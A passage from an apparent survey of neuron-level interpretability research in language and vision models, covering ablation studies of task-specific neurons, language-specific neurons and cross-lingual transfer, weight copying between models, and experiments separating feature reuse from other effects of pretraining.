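Zeroing these neurons in Qwen3-14B cut its accuracy on mathematics from 86.4% to 0.2%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons only lowered it to 84.7%. Accuracy on everyday physics fell from 87.5% to 0.8%. These questions have two options, so a model that knew no physics but could still pick an option would get about half of them right. A score near zero means that the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers.

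Many of the chosen neurons were the same for all seven tasks.

| Model | Neurons per task | Shared by all seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,570 | 2,055 (37%) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5,488 | 1,078 (20%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9,338 | 1,310 (14%) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4,945 | 359 (7%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 (6%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 (6%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 |

In the two Qwen models, zeroing any one task's neurons reduced accuracy on nearly every task to almost zero. The researchers then removed the shared neurons from each set and zeroed only the rest. Accuracy fell mainly on the selection task and stayed about the same on the others. In Qwen3-8B, sparing just 316 of 5,529 neurons produced this result, so zeroing a small shared group seems to have caused most of the damage to other tasks. Zeroing those 316 alone would test this directly. Replacing their activations with their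 averages would also help, since Yavuz's experiment with capital cities showed that zeroing can do damage by removing a constant the network relies on.

This largely reconciles the study with the one by Han and colleagues. Subtracting the altered input removes constant neurons before the ranking, while the legal study includes them in the ranking and then removes the shared ones. In both cases, the remaining neurons affect the task used to select them and related tasks much more than other tasks.

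The evidence for task-specific neurons is uneven, however. In Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, the effects were already fairly specific before the researchers removed anything. But the intact Gemma 4 scored only 0.8% on everyday physics and 2.4% on Chinese law, and GPT-OSS scored 5.0% on medicine and 6.2% on Chinese law. An ablation can't lower scores like these by much, so the lack of damage is weak evidence that the neurons are task-specific. Zeroing random neurons raised GPT-OSS's physics score from 11.2% to 38.9%, which suggests that its low scores reflected how it formatted its answers more than what it knew. Gemma 3 started from better scores, but zeroing random neurons lowered its Swiss law score from 39.8% to 7.4%.

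The neurons for the three legal tasks overlapped relatively strongly, and zeroing one legal task's neurons tended to hurt performance on the other two. The researchers suggest that some components serve legal reasoning in several jurisdictions. These components might instead serve multiple-choice questions. In four of the models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and everyday physics, which are multiple-choice too, unlike mathematics and translation. GPT-OSS fits this explanation less well, because its legal neurons overlapped with those for mathematics.

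### Neurons that help one task and hurt another

Ablation studies usually look for neurons that support a task. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) also looked for neurons that work against it. Their method, NeuronLLM, turns every task into questions with four lettered options and asks each question three times with the options in a different order, so that a lucky guess counts for less. It scores neurons by their estimated effect on the probability of the right letter, then labels the 100 highest-scoring neurons "good" for the task and the 100 lowest-scoring "bad". Researchers can lower the model's performance on the task by silencing good neurons and doubling the activations of bad ones, or raise it by doing the reverse.

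Li and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models and Baichuan 2 7B on recognising names, splitting sentences into phrases, judging sentiment, and answering commonsense questions. Some neurons appeared in the sets for more than one task. The table shows the average fall in accuracy across the four tasks, relative to the intact model, when they used up to 100 neurons to weaken the model.

| Model | Neurons chosen for each task | Neurons common to several tasks |
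|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 38.5% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 54.2% | 53.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.0% | 14.5% |

In the two smaller models, disabling the common neurons caused most of the damage that disabling the specially chosen ones did. Every task required the model to reply with A, B, C or D, so some of the common neurons may simply help it choose a letter. When the researchers excluded the common neurons, disabling the others mainly affected the task they came from.

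In a separate experiment on Llama 2 7B, adjusting neurons to improve one task made another worse. Adjusting 1,200 sentiment neurons raised accuracy on sentiment by 10.7% and lowered it on commonsense questions by 11.8%. Adjusting 500 commonsense neurons raised commonsense accuracy by 10.7% and lowered sentiment accuracy by 18.3%. The researchers conclude that the same neuron can help one task and hurt another.

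That is plausible, but the experiment shows it only for large groups of neurons on one pair of tasks. Changing 1,200 neurons could hurt an unrelated task just by disturbing the network, and changing matched random groups would show how much of the harm comes from that. The effects also rest on few questions. The researchers count a question as understood if the model gets at least two of its three versions right. Changing the sentiment neurons lowered the number of commonsense questions understood from 50 to 47 out of 100, and changing the commonsense neurons lowered the number of sentiment questions understood from 50 to 41. In other cases, strengthening one task's neurons improved a different task.

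Two tasks might both depend heavily on the same neuron, but one might improve when the neuron is more active and the other when it is less active. A Jaccard score counts that neuron as shared, just like one that helps both tasks. If such neurons exist, training on one task could make the other worse even when the tasks' overlap is high.

### Reuse between particular tasks

In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) gave two models that read both images and text the same 12,000 photographs for four tasks: answering a question about the photograph, reading text in it, writing a caption, and saying whether a caption matched it. Because every task used the same photographs, differences between the tasks' neurons can't come from different images.

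HONES finds the attention heads that a task depends on, then disrupts them and measures how much less each neuron contributes to the words of the right answer. Masking the top 1% of neurons lowered performance by an average of 18.4% in LLaVA-1.5 and 21.9% in Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 1.2% and 2.0% for random neurons.

The researchers grouped these neurons by the exact combination of tasks they were selected for. Most were selected for only one. The table shows the relative drops in LLaVA-1.5's performance after masking different groups.

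| Test task | Neurons for this task only | Most damaging shared group | Neurons for all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 5.9% | 10.7% (with caption matching) | 1.4% |
| Reading text | 6.5% | 9.8% (with question answering) | 0.2% |
| Writing captions | 6.2% | 14.3% (with question answering and reading) | 3.9% |
| Matching captions | 2.7% | 6.3% (with question answering) | 1.2% |

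Disabling the same groups also lowered performance the most in Qwen2.5-VL. For every task, the most damaging group included neurons also selected for question answering, so Wang and colleagues describe question answering as a hub. They also write that shared neurons matter more than task-specific ones, but their comparison favours shared neurons because the table compares the most damaging of each task's seven shared groups with a single task-specific group. For question answering, disabling any of the other six shared groups lowered performance by at most 1.4%. Reuse seems to be concentrated in a few combinations of tasks.

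Which neurons two tasks appear to share can also depend on the inputs. Many of the photographs contain writing, such as shop signs, which is apparently why LLaVA used reading neurons when captioning them. When the researchers covered the writing, masking the neurons shared by captioning, question answering and reading lowered caption scores by 4.4%, compared with 14.3% before. Masking the neurons shared by only captioning and question answering lowered them by 11.0%, compared with 5.0% before.

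Some groups of neurons also interfered with other tasks. In LLaVA, masking the neurons specific to caption matching improved text reading by 2.3% and captioning by 2.7%. These effects are small but consistent with the NeuronLLM result.

### Components chosen by the outcome of a whole solution

The studies described so far choose neurons by their effect on an answer's words or probability. In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model write a full solution to a problem, then check whether the final answer is right. Their score, Integrated Policy Gradient, estimates how much each component, either a coordinate of the model's hidden state or a sparse autoencoder feature, made the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely, summed over every token the model wrote. They then multiply the activations of the top components by a constant,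 which can strengthen or weaken the model's reasoning.

They report that the effects carry over to other datasets and other domains. This doesn't necessarily contradict the separation Han and colleagues found. A component that helps a model keep to a plan or check its work could raise its success rate in mathematics, and would probably also help with coding or commonsense questions. It would hardly affect the choice between 101 and 102 at the end of "86 + 15 =", where there is nothing to plan. A score based on long solutions is more likely to pick out such general components than one based on pairs of nearly identical problems, which tends to favor specific components.

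### How the threshold changes the answer

The number of neurons researchers select also affects how separate two tasks look. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis at several thresholds. They averaged the overlaps over all six models and ran the ablations on Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons kept | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, other domains | Accuracy drop, same domain | Accuracy drop, other domains |
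|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Ablation does 13 times as much damage within a domain as across domains at the strictest threshold, but less than three times as much at the loosest. The overlap between domains at the 5% threshold is also well above the 2.6% expected by chance, so the added neurons are not just random. The domains are separate mainly in their few highest-scoring neurons and have much more in common further down the ranking.

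Similarly, in the legal study, zeroing the top 1% of neurons reduced performance on nearly every task to close to zero, while zeroing only the top 0.3% had task-specific effects for some tasks in five of the seven models. A claim that two tasks use separate neurons is therefore incomplete without the percentage of neurons zeroed.

The threshold can't explain everything, though, because HONES masked 1% of neurons and lowered performance by about a fifth, whereas the legal study zeroed 0.5% and eliminated it. The more likely reason is that the legal study's score ranks neurons highly if the model needs them to produce any answer. The legal study also includes attention units and uses different models and tasks, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

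The mix of tasks also affects the overlap. Nine of the 20 formal tasks in Han and colleagues' study are arithmetic, including the same additions in digits and in words, which should raise the overlap within that domain. The four image tasks have no such near-duplicates, so it is less surprising that most of their neurons belong to only one task.

### Where the shared neurons came from

All of these experiments intervene on a trained model. They give good evidence that related tasks depend on some of the same neurons, at least for choosing the right answer, but they don't show whether the model developed those neurons for one task and then reused them for another.

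Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to this question in *Weight Patching* because they compare a base model with a version trained further to follow instructions. They point out that a component can look important because it collects signals from earlier layers, even though its own weights contain little of the ability. So they copy a component's weights, rather than its activations, from the instruction-trained model into the base model. A neuron's weights determine its activation and the fixed vector it adds to the layer's output.

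To measure the effect, they first find a direction in the trained model's internal state that separates prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it. They then compute how much of the gap between the two models the copied weights close:

recovery = (patched − base) / (trained − base)

Each term is the similarity between a model's internal state and the instruction direction. If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the trained one and 0.3 after copying one neuron's weights, the recovery is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. Copying every neuron's weights in turn would take too long, so Sun and colleagues estimate each neuron's effect from gradients, much as attribution patching does.

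They describe a sequence of stages in which components in early layers supply the signal, attention heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and later modules specific to the instruction turn it into a response. Two instructions could therefore follow the same general route but depend on different components in the late layers. An overlap score computed only from those layers would then be low.

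This connects particular weights to a particular stage of training, which none of the ablations do. But it recovers an internal signal rather than the accuracy gained on a later task. None of the six studies trains one model on a target task after a source task and another without the source task, then tests whether the shared neurons account for the difference.

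## Changing selected neurons to bring about transfer

If certain neurons carry knowledge from one task to another, strengthening them should increase the transfer. This is a more demanding test than ablation, because it is much easier to make a network worse than to improve it. Researchers have tried it mostly on transfer between languages. A model that learns a task from English examples can usually do the same task in Hindi, though less accurately. The obvious way to try to close this gap is to strengthen the neurons that respond to Hindi.

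### Language-specific neurons and the LAPE score

Language-specific neurons are active mainly on text in one language or a few. The usual way to find them is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tianyi Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each language l, researchers measure the share of tokens on which a neuron's activation is above zero, aₗ. They divide each share by the sum over all languages and take the entropy of the result:

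pₗ = aₗ / Σ aₖ

LAPE = −Σ pₗ ln pₗ

The score is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language and highest if it is equally active in all of them. With three languages, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10.

| Neuron | English | Chinese | Hindi | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | 60% | 0.28 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |
| C | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.28 |

Neuron A is a good candidate for a Hindi neuron, and B is not. Neuron C has the same score as A but is almost never active, so researchers also require a minimum level of activity.

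A neuron's LAPE score depends on which languages are in the set. Suppose neuron A is also active on 60% of Urdu tokens. Adding Urdu raises its score from 0.28 to 0.84, and it no longer looks specific to Hindi. LAPE also measures only how often a neuron is active, not whether the model's performance depends on it.

### Overwriting the neurons

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral Nemo (12 billion) on English examples of two tasks. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it finds the words in a passage that answer a question. They tested the models on both tasks in Vietnamese and Hindi, on XNLI in Urdu, and on XQuAD in Chinese.

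During the Hindi test, for example, they overwrote the activations of the Hindi neurons with fixed values. They used each neuron's average activation on Hindi Wikipedia text, or a high percentile, to strengthen it, and zero or a low percentile to switch it off.

On XNLI, changing the selected neurons raised accuracy in only 11 of 96 combinations (two models, two ways of choosing neurons, three languages and eight replacement values). The largest gain was 0.6 points, for Vietnamese, and neither Hindi nor Urdu gained more than 0.4. A gain of 0.6 points could easily be chance when it is the best of 96 results.

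The second way of choosing neurons, Activation Probability 90p, doesn't depend on the set of languages. It ranks neurons by how often their activation exceeds a 90th percentile. The published formula uses each neuron's own 90th percentile, which every neuron exceeds about 10% of the time, so it couldn't rank them. Mondal and colleagues also describe the threshold as a percentile of the overall distribution of activations. That threshold would work, and it would pick neurons that are often strongly active on Hindi, including any that are just as active on English.

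The two methods chose largely different neurons, and the choice greatly affected the results on XQuAD. The table shows Llama's results on the Chinese questions, with the percentage of exactly matching answers first and F1 in brackets. F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| Replacement value | LAPE neurons | Activation Probability 90p neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 56 (77.5) | 56 (77.5) |
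| Average | 10 (62.8) | 61 (80.7) |
| 90th percentile | 3 (56.1) | 56 (78.8) |
| Zero | 33 (63.2) | 55 (78.5) |

Setting the selected neurons to their average activation raised exact match from 56 to 61 with one method and cut it to 10 with the other. The gain didn't generalise, since the same intervention lowered Llama's scores in Vietnamese and Hindi, and lowered Mistral's exact match in Chinese from 47 to 46.

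The drop to 10 also overstates how much worse the model got, because F1 fell much less. In Mistral, setting the Chinese LAPE neurons to their average activation cut exact match from 47 to 24 but F1 only from 74.9 to 74.0. The model's answers apparently still came from the right part of the passage but included slightly too much or too little of it.

### What zeroing did

Mondal and colleagues found that setting a language's neurons to zero raised the models' perplexity on text in that language, meaning the models predicted it less well. They report no comparable loss on the tasks and argue that setting a neuron to zero may not switch it off. Their activation statistics give this some support. In Llama, the 75th percentile of activation on Vietnamese text, averaged over neurons, was about −0.05, so setting a typical neuron to zero raises it above its usual value.

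The claim about task performance holds for XNLI, where zeroing lowered the score by at most 1.6 points. It doesn't hold for XQuAD with LAPE neurons, where zeroing lowered exact match by 9 to 23 points in Llama and by 16 to 33 in Mistral. This may be because XNLI requires only one of three labels, while XQuAD requires exact words in the target language. Without zeroing the same number of random neurons for comparison, we can't tell how much of the loss is specific to these neurons, but the results suggest that the models use them for question answering. The title's claim that these neurons "do not facilitate" transfer is therefore broader than the evidence, which shows that these particular changes didn't increase it.

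Mondal and colleagues suggest that the changes failed because the neurons are polysemantic and also carry information about the task. The method of strengthening the neurons makes this problem worse. Fixing a neuron's activation at its average (mean ablation) removes any information it passes to later layers about the particular sentence. Fixing it at its 90th percentile removes the same information and adds an unusually strong constant signal.

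*Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) blends new values with the original activations instead of overwriting them. It reports that such changes can improve transfer between languages if their direction and size are right, which suggests that overwriting was part of the problem.

### Fine-tuning the neurons

Mondal and colleagues also trained the selected neurons using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. They masked the correction so that it affected only the selected neurons. In each case they also trained the attention layers and the classifier. The table shows Llama's XNLI accuracy after training different neurons on the English examples.

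| Neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Target language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Random, 10 per layer | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.8 |

Changing random neurons worked as well as changing the selected ones. Mondal and colleagues conclude that training the attention layers was already enough for the task, which would mean that changing neurons could add little.

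Another possible explanation is the training data. LAPE selects Hindi neurons partly because they are rarely active on other languages, but the experiment then trains them on English. They can learn little from text that hardly activates them. The learning rate for XNLI was also only one millionth, so the neurons may barely have changed.

In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025) trained LAPE neurons on text in the target language and got much better results. They worked with three models, including the two that Mondal and colleagues used, and 12 languages, such as Welsh, Georgian and Nepali. For each language, they trained only the weights of that language's neurons, on up to 100 million tokens. In Llama, this meant 1,150 neurons for Georgian and 6,020 for Welsh, or between 0.2% and 0.9% of the model's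 parameters.

On average, training the selected neurons improved performance in the target language more than training the whole model, using LoRA, or training an equal number of random neurons. The random control used the same learning rate and amount of text, so the choice of neurons seems to have mattered. Llama's average score on general English tests stayed about the same, at 63.0 compared with 63.1.

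The two studies are compatible because they tested different uses of language-specific neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues show that these neurons are a good place to store new knowledge of a language. Mondal and colleagues tested whether changing them helps a model apply what it learned in English to another language. Some of the improvement in the first study may also involve transfer, since the tests included reading comprehension and the training text contained no comprehension exercises. Separating transfer from better knowledge of the language would require a model that learns the language equally well but has never learned comprehension in English.

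### Control over the language of the output

Strengthening a language's neurons does have a large effect on which language a model writes in. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) gave three small models unfinished factual sentences in Indonesian and set another language's LAPE neurons to high values. Averaged over languages, the model's preference shifted towards the answer in that other language for about 90% of the facts, compared with only 10% to 18% when the neurons were set to their 10th percentile. These figures include even small shifts, so the model would not always have given its answer in the new language.

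*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar intervention that changes two groups of neurons at once. It replaces the activations of the source language's neurons with a language-neutral baseline and sets the target language's neurons to their average activation for that language.

The effect on task performance was much smaller. Rahmanisa and colleagues tested six models on factual knowledge and commonsense reasoning while strengthening the neurons for either the test's language or another language. The table gives the range of average changes across the models, in percentage points.

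| Test | Own language's neurons | Another language's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Include-lite (knowledge) | +0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +0.5 |
| XWinograd (commonsense) | −0.8 to +1.3 | −7.2 to −3.4 |
| XCOPA (commonsense) | −0.4 to +0.1 | −6.0 to −1.4 |

Some languages gained as much as 10%, but the averages are close to those Mondal and colleagues found. A neuron can therefore determine the language of an answer while having almost no influence on whether the answer is right.

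### Transfer neurons

The results of three other studies seem more favourable to the idea that neurons carry knowledge between languages, but these studies concern different neurons from the ones Mondal and colleagues changed, or use different kinds of test.

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) describes how a model's hidden state (the vector it passes from layer to layer) changes across layers. In the early layers, sentences in different languages form separate clusters. In the middle layers, the clusters move closer together, so that a sentence and its translation have similar hidden states. In the last layers, the clusters separate again. Tezuka and Inoue propose that certain neurons cause these movements. Type-1 neurons push the hidden state towards a shared, mostly English space, and Type-2 neurons push it back towards the output language.

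To score a neuron, they measure how much its contribution alone moves the hidden state towards the centre of the space in question:

score = average of [ sim(h + αv, C) − sim(h, C) ]

Here h is the hidden state just before the MLP layer adds its output, α is the neuron's activation, v is its fixed vector, C is the average hidden state in the target space, and sim is cosine similarity. In two dimensions, suppose h is (1, 0) and C points towards (1, 1), so their similarity is 0.71. If the neuron adds (0, 0.1) to h, the similarity rises to 0.77 and the score for that sentence is about 0.07.

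They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring Type-1 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, to zero. After this, the hidden states of a sentence and its translation were no longer much more similar than those of two unrelated sentences. The model also got worse at factual questions it had previously answered well. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
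|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the intact model | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change, Type-1 neurons zeroed | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Change, random neurons zeroed | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Tezuka and Inoue got similar results on a harder reasoning test and conclude that Type-1 neurons are essential for reasoning. But the damage was greatest in Dutch and Italian, whose sentences start close to the English space and should need the least moving, and smallest in Japanese and Korean, whose sentences start farthest away. One would expect the reverse if the damage came from failing to reach the shared space.

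The Type-1 neurons may also do something the model needs for any question. The Dutch and Italian sets have a Jaccard overlap of 0.75, so they are mostly the same neurons. Zeroing them during English questions would be a useful check, because English text shouldn't need moving.

These results are compatible with those of Mondal and colleagues. Most Type-1 neurons are only weakly associated with any one language, so LAPE would tend to miss them. Type-2 neurons are more language-specific, and Tezuka and Inoue think some of them are the neurons that earlier studies found. If so, Mondal and colleagues were mostly strengthening neurons that help produce Hindi, and strengthening the ones that bring Hindi questions into the shared space might have been more useful. Nobody knows whether that would help, because Tezuka and Inoue only disabled those neurons and left training them to future work.

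### Using shared neurons to choose a language for the prompt

Prompted by Mondal's negative result, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether neurons shared between languages might be more useful, in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*. Their method, BridgeX-ICL, chooses a third language for the model to use as a bridge. For example, Llama 3 correctly translated 47.0% of Arabic words into Hebrew, and 64.5% when the prompt named English as an intermediate step.

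To choose a bridge language, the researchers find the neurons that are most often active in both the source and the target language. They then measure how strongly the activations of these neurons depend on those of neurons specific to each candidate bridge, while the model translates words it is known to translate correctly. They choose the candidate with the strongest dependence in the middle layers.

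Over 15 language pairs, word translation improved by an average of 8.5 points in Llama and 3.5 in Mistral. Most of this gain comes from having any bridge language. The table compares the average gains on the 12 pairs for which English was available as a bridge.

| Model | Bridge chosen by neurons | Always English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1 | 5.0 |

For nine of these 12 pairs in Llama, the method chose English anyway. Like the ON score, BridgeX-ICL uses overlap only to make a choice and doesn't change any neurons.

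### Models that learn one language before another

*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* is the only one of these studies that controls when a model learns each language. The researchers trained each small GPT-2 model on one of 15 first languages and added English either from the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of the 64,000 training steps. They compared each model with one trained only on English.

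They tested the models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They counted how often the bilingual model was right where the English-only model was wrong, which they call positive transfer, and how often the reverse happened, which they call negative transfer. Counting them separately is useful because equal gains and losses would otherwise cancel out. But two English-only models trained from different random weights would also disagree on some pairs, and those disagreements would count as both kinds of transfer. The bilingual models also saw less English, especially when English came late in training.

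The researchers identified units in the MLP and attention layers that respond more strongly to grammatical English sentences. Zeroing these units lowered accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units. The researchers then placed a translation in the first language before each English sentence. Zeroing the grammar units that were active both with and without this translation lowered accuracy more than twice as much as zeroing those active only with it.

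They also tested which components are responsible for the translation's influence. The presence of the translation made zeroing attention units more harmful when the first language was similar to English and less harmful when it was distant. For models that learned English last, the correlation between this effect and language distance was −0.73. MLP neurons showed no significant correlation, and the researchers conclude that attention drives the transfer.

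This result does little to explain why changing MLP neurons achieved so little in the larger models. A transformer can move information from one sentence to another only through attention, so the effect of a preceding translation has to pass through it. Mondal's models had no English text in their input when they answered in Hindi. Whatever they had learned from English was in their weights, and this experiment provides little evidence about which weights those were.

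### Why damage from disabling doesn't mean that boosting helps

It is tempting to reason that if removing a neuron makes a model worse, turning it up should make the model better. Training gives a reason to expect otherwise. Multiplying a neuron's activation by c has the same effect as multiplying its fixed vector by c, and that vector is one of the weights that training adjusts. If a longer vector would have lowered the loss, training would have tended to lengthen it. At a minimum of the training loss L, the slope with respect to c is zero at c = 1, and nearby

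L(c) ≈ L(1) + ½k(c − 1)²

where k is zero or positive. If k is 0.4, removing the neuron (c = 0) raises the loss by 0.2, and so does doubling it (c = 2). In this approximation, the neurons that do the most damage when disabled also do the most damage when doubled.

The argument applies to the average over all the training text. Hindi is a small part of that text, so the best setting for Hindi questions may not be c = 1, which is why boosting could work. But the best setting could be 1.2 or 0.8, and removing the neuron would do damage either way, so ablation doesn't show whether to raise or lower c.

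A neuron can also be necessary without limiting the model's performance. A model with a poor Urdu vocabulary may need its Urdu neurons to answer at all, but increasing their activations won't add words to that vocabulary.

Boosting neurons can still work when researchers choose them for that purpose, as in the NeuronLLM experiments. NeuronLLM scores neurons by whether they help or hurt a task, whereas LAPE selects them only by which language activates them.

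Boosting neurons can raise accuracy without increasing transfer. Suppose training on English raises a model's accuracy in Hindi from 40% to 70%, and boosting some neurons adds 5 points to both the trained and the untrained model. They now score 75% and 45%, so the gain from transfer is still 30 points. To show that a change increases transfer, researchers have to apply it to both models and check that the trained one improves more.

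### Copying weights between models

Another approach is to copy weights from a model that already has the ability. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use activations to decide which weights to copy. Their main experiment uses a maths model and a general model, both developed from the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B. The maths model is very good at maths in English and Chinese but worse than the general model at science in other languages. The researchers wanted to restore its science ability without losing the maths.

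Their method, ACT, has three steps:

1. Run both models on the same science questions and record the output of every channel. A channel is one coordinate of the output of any module, including the attention layers, so most channels aren't neurons in the usual sense.
2. Average the absolute difference between the two models' outputs for each channel over the answer tokens, and select the 1% of channels with the largest differences. Do this for each of nine languages and combine the selections.
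3. Move the maths model's weights for those channels part of the way towards the general model's.

For a selected channel, the new weights are

new = maths + λ(general − maths)

With λ at 0.4, a weight that is 1.0 in the maths model and 2.0 in the general model becomes 1.4. All other weights stay as they were. The combined selection covered 4.73% of the model's parameters.

Jin and colleagues compared ACT with three model-merging methods that don't use activations. Task Arithmetic moves every weight, TIES keeps only the larger changes, and DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest. The last two columns show results after brief fine-tuning on maths and science examples, for which ACT copied more channels.

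| Method | Maths | Science | Maths, fine-tuned | Science, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model, nothing copied | 88.2 | 12.3 | 81.2 | 16.7 |
| Task Arithmetic | 87.6 | 13.4 | 84.0 | 17.1 |
| TIES | 88.4 | 13.0 | 82.0 | 15.7 |
| DARE | 88.6 | 13.2 | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| ACT | 87.4 | 16.0 | 85.0 | 19.2 |

ACT did best on science in both settings, but copying alone closed only 28% of the gap to the general model, which scored 25.5. These scores are hard to interpret because the science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would give 25%. The general model scored barely above that, and the maths model scored so far below it that it must often have failed to give a usable answer. ACT may have done more to restore the model's ability to answer in the expected form than its knowledge of science.

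The advantage nearly disappeared when Jin and colleagues merged three versions of Llama 2 that specialised in maths, science and code. ACT averaged 41.8, compared with 41.6 for both Task Arithmetic and DARE, and it was barely selective, since it used the top 90% of channels for each ability. Neither experiment copied an equal number of random channels as a control. DARE is the closest to such a control, but when it keeps only 1% of the changes, it multiplies them by 100, which can ruin the model by itself.

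Jin and colleagues describe the selected channels as specific to each ability. In the Qwen models, the channels depend more on the language than on the subject. Those for maths in Arabic overlap by 81% with those for science in Arabic, but by only 25% with those for maths in English.

Jin and colleagues also ranked channels by how much their weights differed between the two models. For maths and science in English and Arabic, only 3.8% to 5.6% of the channels with the largest activation differences were also in the top 1% by weight difference, compared with 1% expected by chance. The overlap varied by language and reached 21.7% for maths in Hungarian. The researchers take the low overlap to mean that activations identify channels that matter for an ability but that fine-tuning may not have trained well.

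A simpler reason for the two rankings to differ is that a channel's output depends on its input as well as its weights. Suppose a channel multiplies its input by 2 in both models, but changes in earlier layers raise that input from 1 to 3. Its output rises from 2 to 6, so it ranks high on activation difference, but copying its weight does nothing because the weight is the same in both models. Another channel's weight might change from 2 to 5, but its output hardly differs if its input is near zero on these questions. Copying weights can help only where the weights differ and the difference affects the answer. Sun and colleagues come closer to measuring this in their weight patching experiments, where they score a component by the estimated effect of copying its weights.

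## Experiments that separate feature reuse from other causes of transfer

Copying weights from one network to another carries over more than features. Source training also changes how large the weights are and where later training starts. Either change could help a network learn a target task, even if no neuron has the same function on both tasks. Feature reuse is the narrower claim that the network uses features it learned on the source task to perform the target task. To test it, researchers damage the features while preserving the other effects of pretraining, then measure how much of the gain from pretraining remains.

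### Freezing copied layers

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into halves A and B, each with about 645,000 photographs. They trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of the network trained on A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B.

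The new network can do worse than one trained entirely on B even when the copied features suit B. One control copied and froze layers from network B itself and retrained the rest on B, so the features had to suit the task. Accuracy still fell when the first three to six layers were frozen, most of all with four or five, because neurons in neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and the new upper layers couldn't relearn the arrangement. When the frozen layers came from A, this problem explained most of the loss at layers 3 to 5. At layers 6 and 7, it mattered more that the features were too specific to A. Tyo and Lipton's Atari agents may have had the same difficulty relearning the arrangement with River Raid.

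When the copied layers could keep learning, networks that started from A ended up 1.6% more accurate on average than networks trained on B from scratch. Longer training doesn't explain this gain, because networks that started from B's own layers trained for just as long, and the networks that started from A still beat them by 1.4%. Weight scale is also unlikely to explain it, since both sets of copied layers came from full training on half of ImageNet and should have had weights of similar size. The remaining explanation is what the layers had learned from A's half of the photographs.

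### Scrambling the target images

Neyshabur and colleagues damaged the target task instead of the network. They pretrained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on four kinds of image: photographs, clip art, quick drawings and chest X-rays. Each target task had 50,000 training images. On clip art, the pretrained network reached 74.3% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for a network trained from scratch.

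They then shuffled square blocks of the target images, using smaller and smaller blocks, down to single pixels. Shuffling single pixels destroys all shapes and preserves only the mix of colours and brightness, so a wheel detector is useless.

As the blocks got smaller, the pretrained network's relative lead in final accuracy shrank on photographs and clip art, as expected if the lead came from visual features. It didn't shrink consistently on quick drawings, which look least like photographs. The pretrained network still fitted its training images about as fast as before, while the network trained from scratch slowed down drastically. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that feature reuse is very important when source and target images look alike, but that much of the gain in training speed comes from low-level statistics, such as the distribution of pixel values.

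The experiment doesn't show that pixel values are responsible, though. Shuffling the images doesn't change the pretrained weights, whose magnitude alone might speed up learning on any images. The experiment also measured speed by average accuracy on the training images, which a network can raise by memorising them.

Fine-tuning from checkpoints saved at different points in pretraining also supports the distinction between speed and accuracy. The gain in speed levelled off by checkpoint 10, while final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until checkpoint 60.

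They also compared the networks' mistakes image by image. On clip art, the pretrained network got 2,940 test images right that the network trained from scratch got wrong, and the reverse was true of 521. When both networks were pretrained, one was right and the other wrong on only 1,203 images. When both were trained from scratch, the figure was 1,631. If a set of neurons is responsible for the improvement from pretraining, ablating it should cause new errors mostly on those 2,940 images.

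### Staying in the same basin

Neyshabur and colleagues also mixed the weights of two trained networks in varying proportions:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

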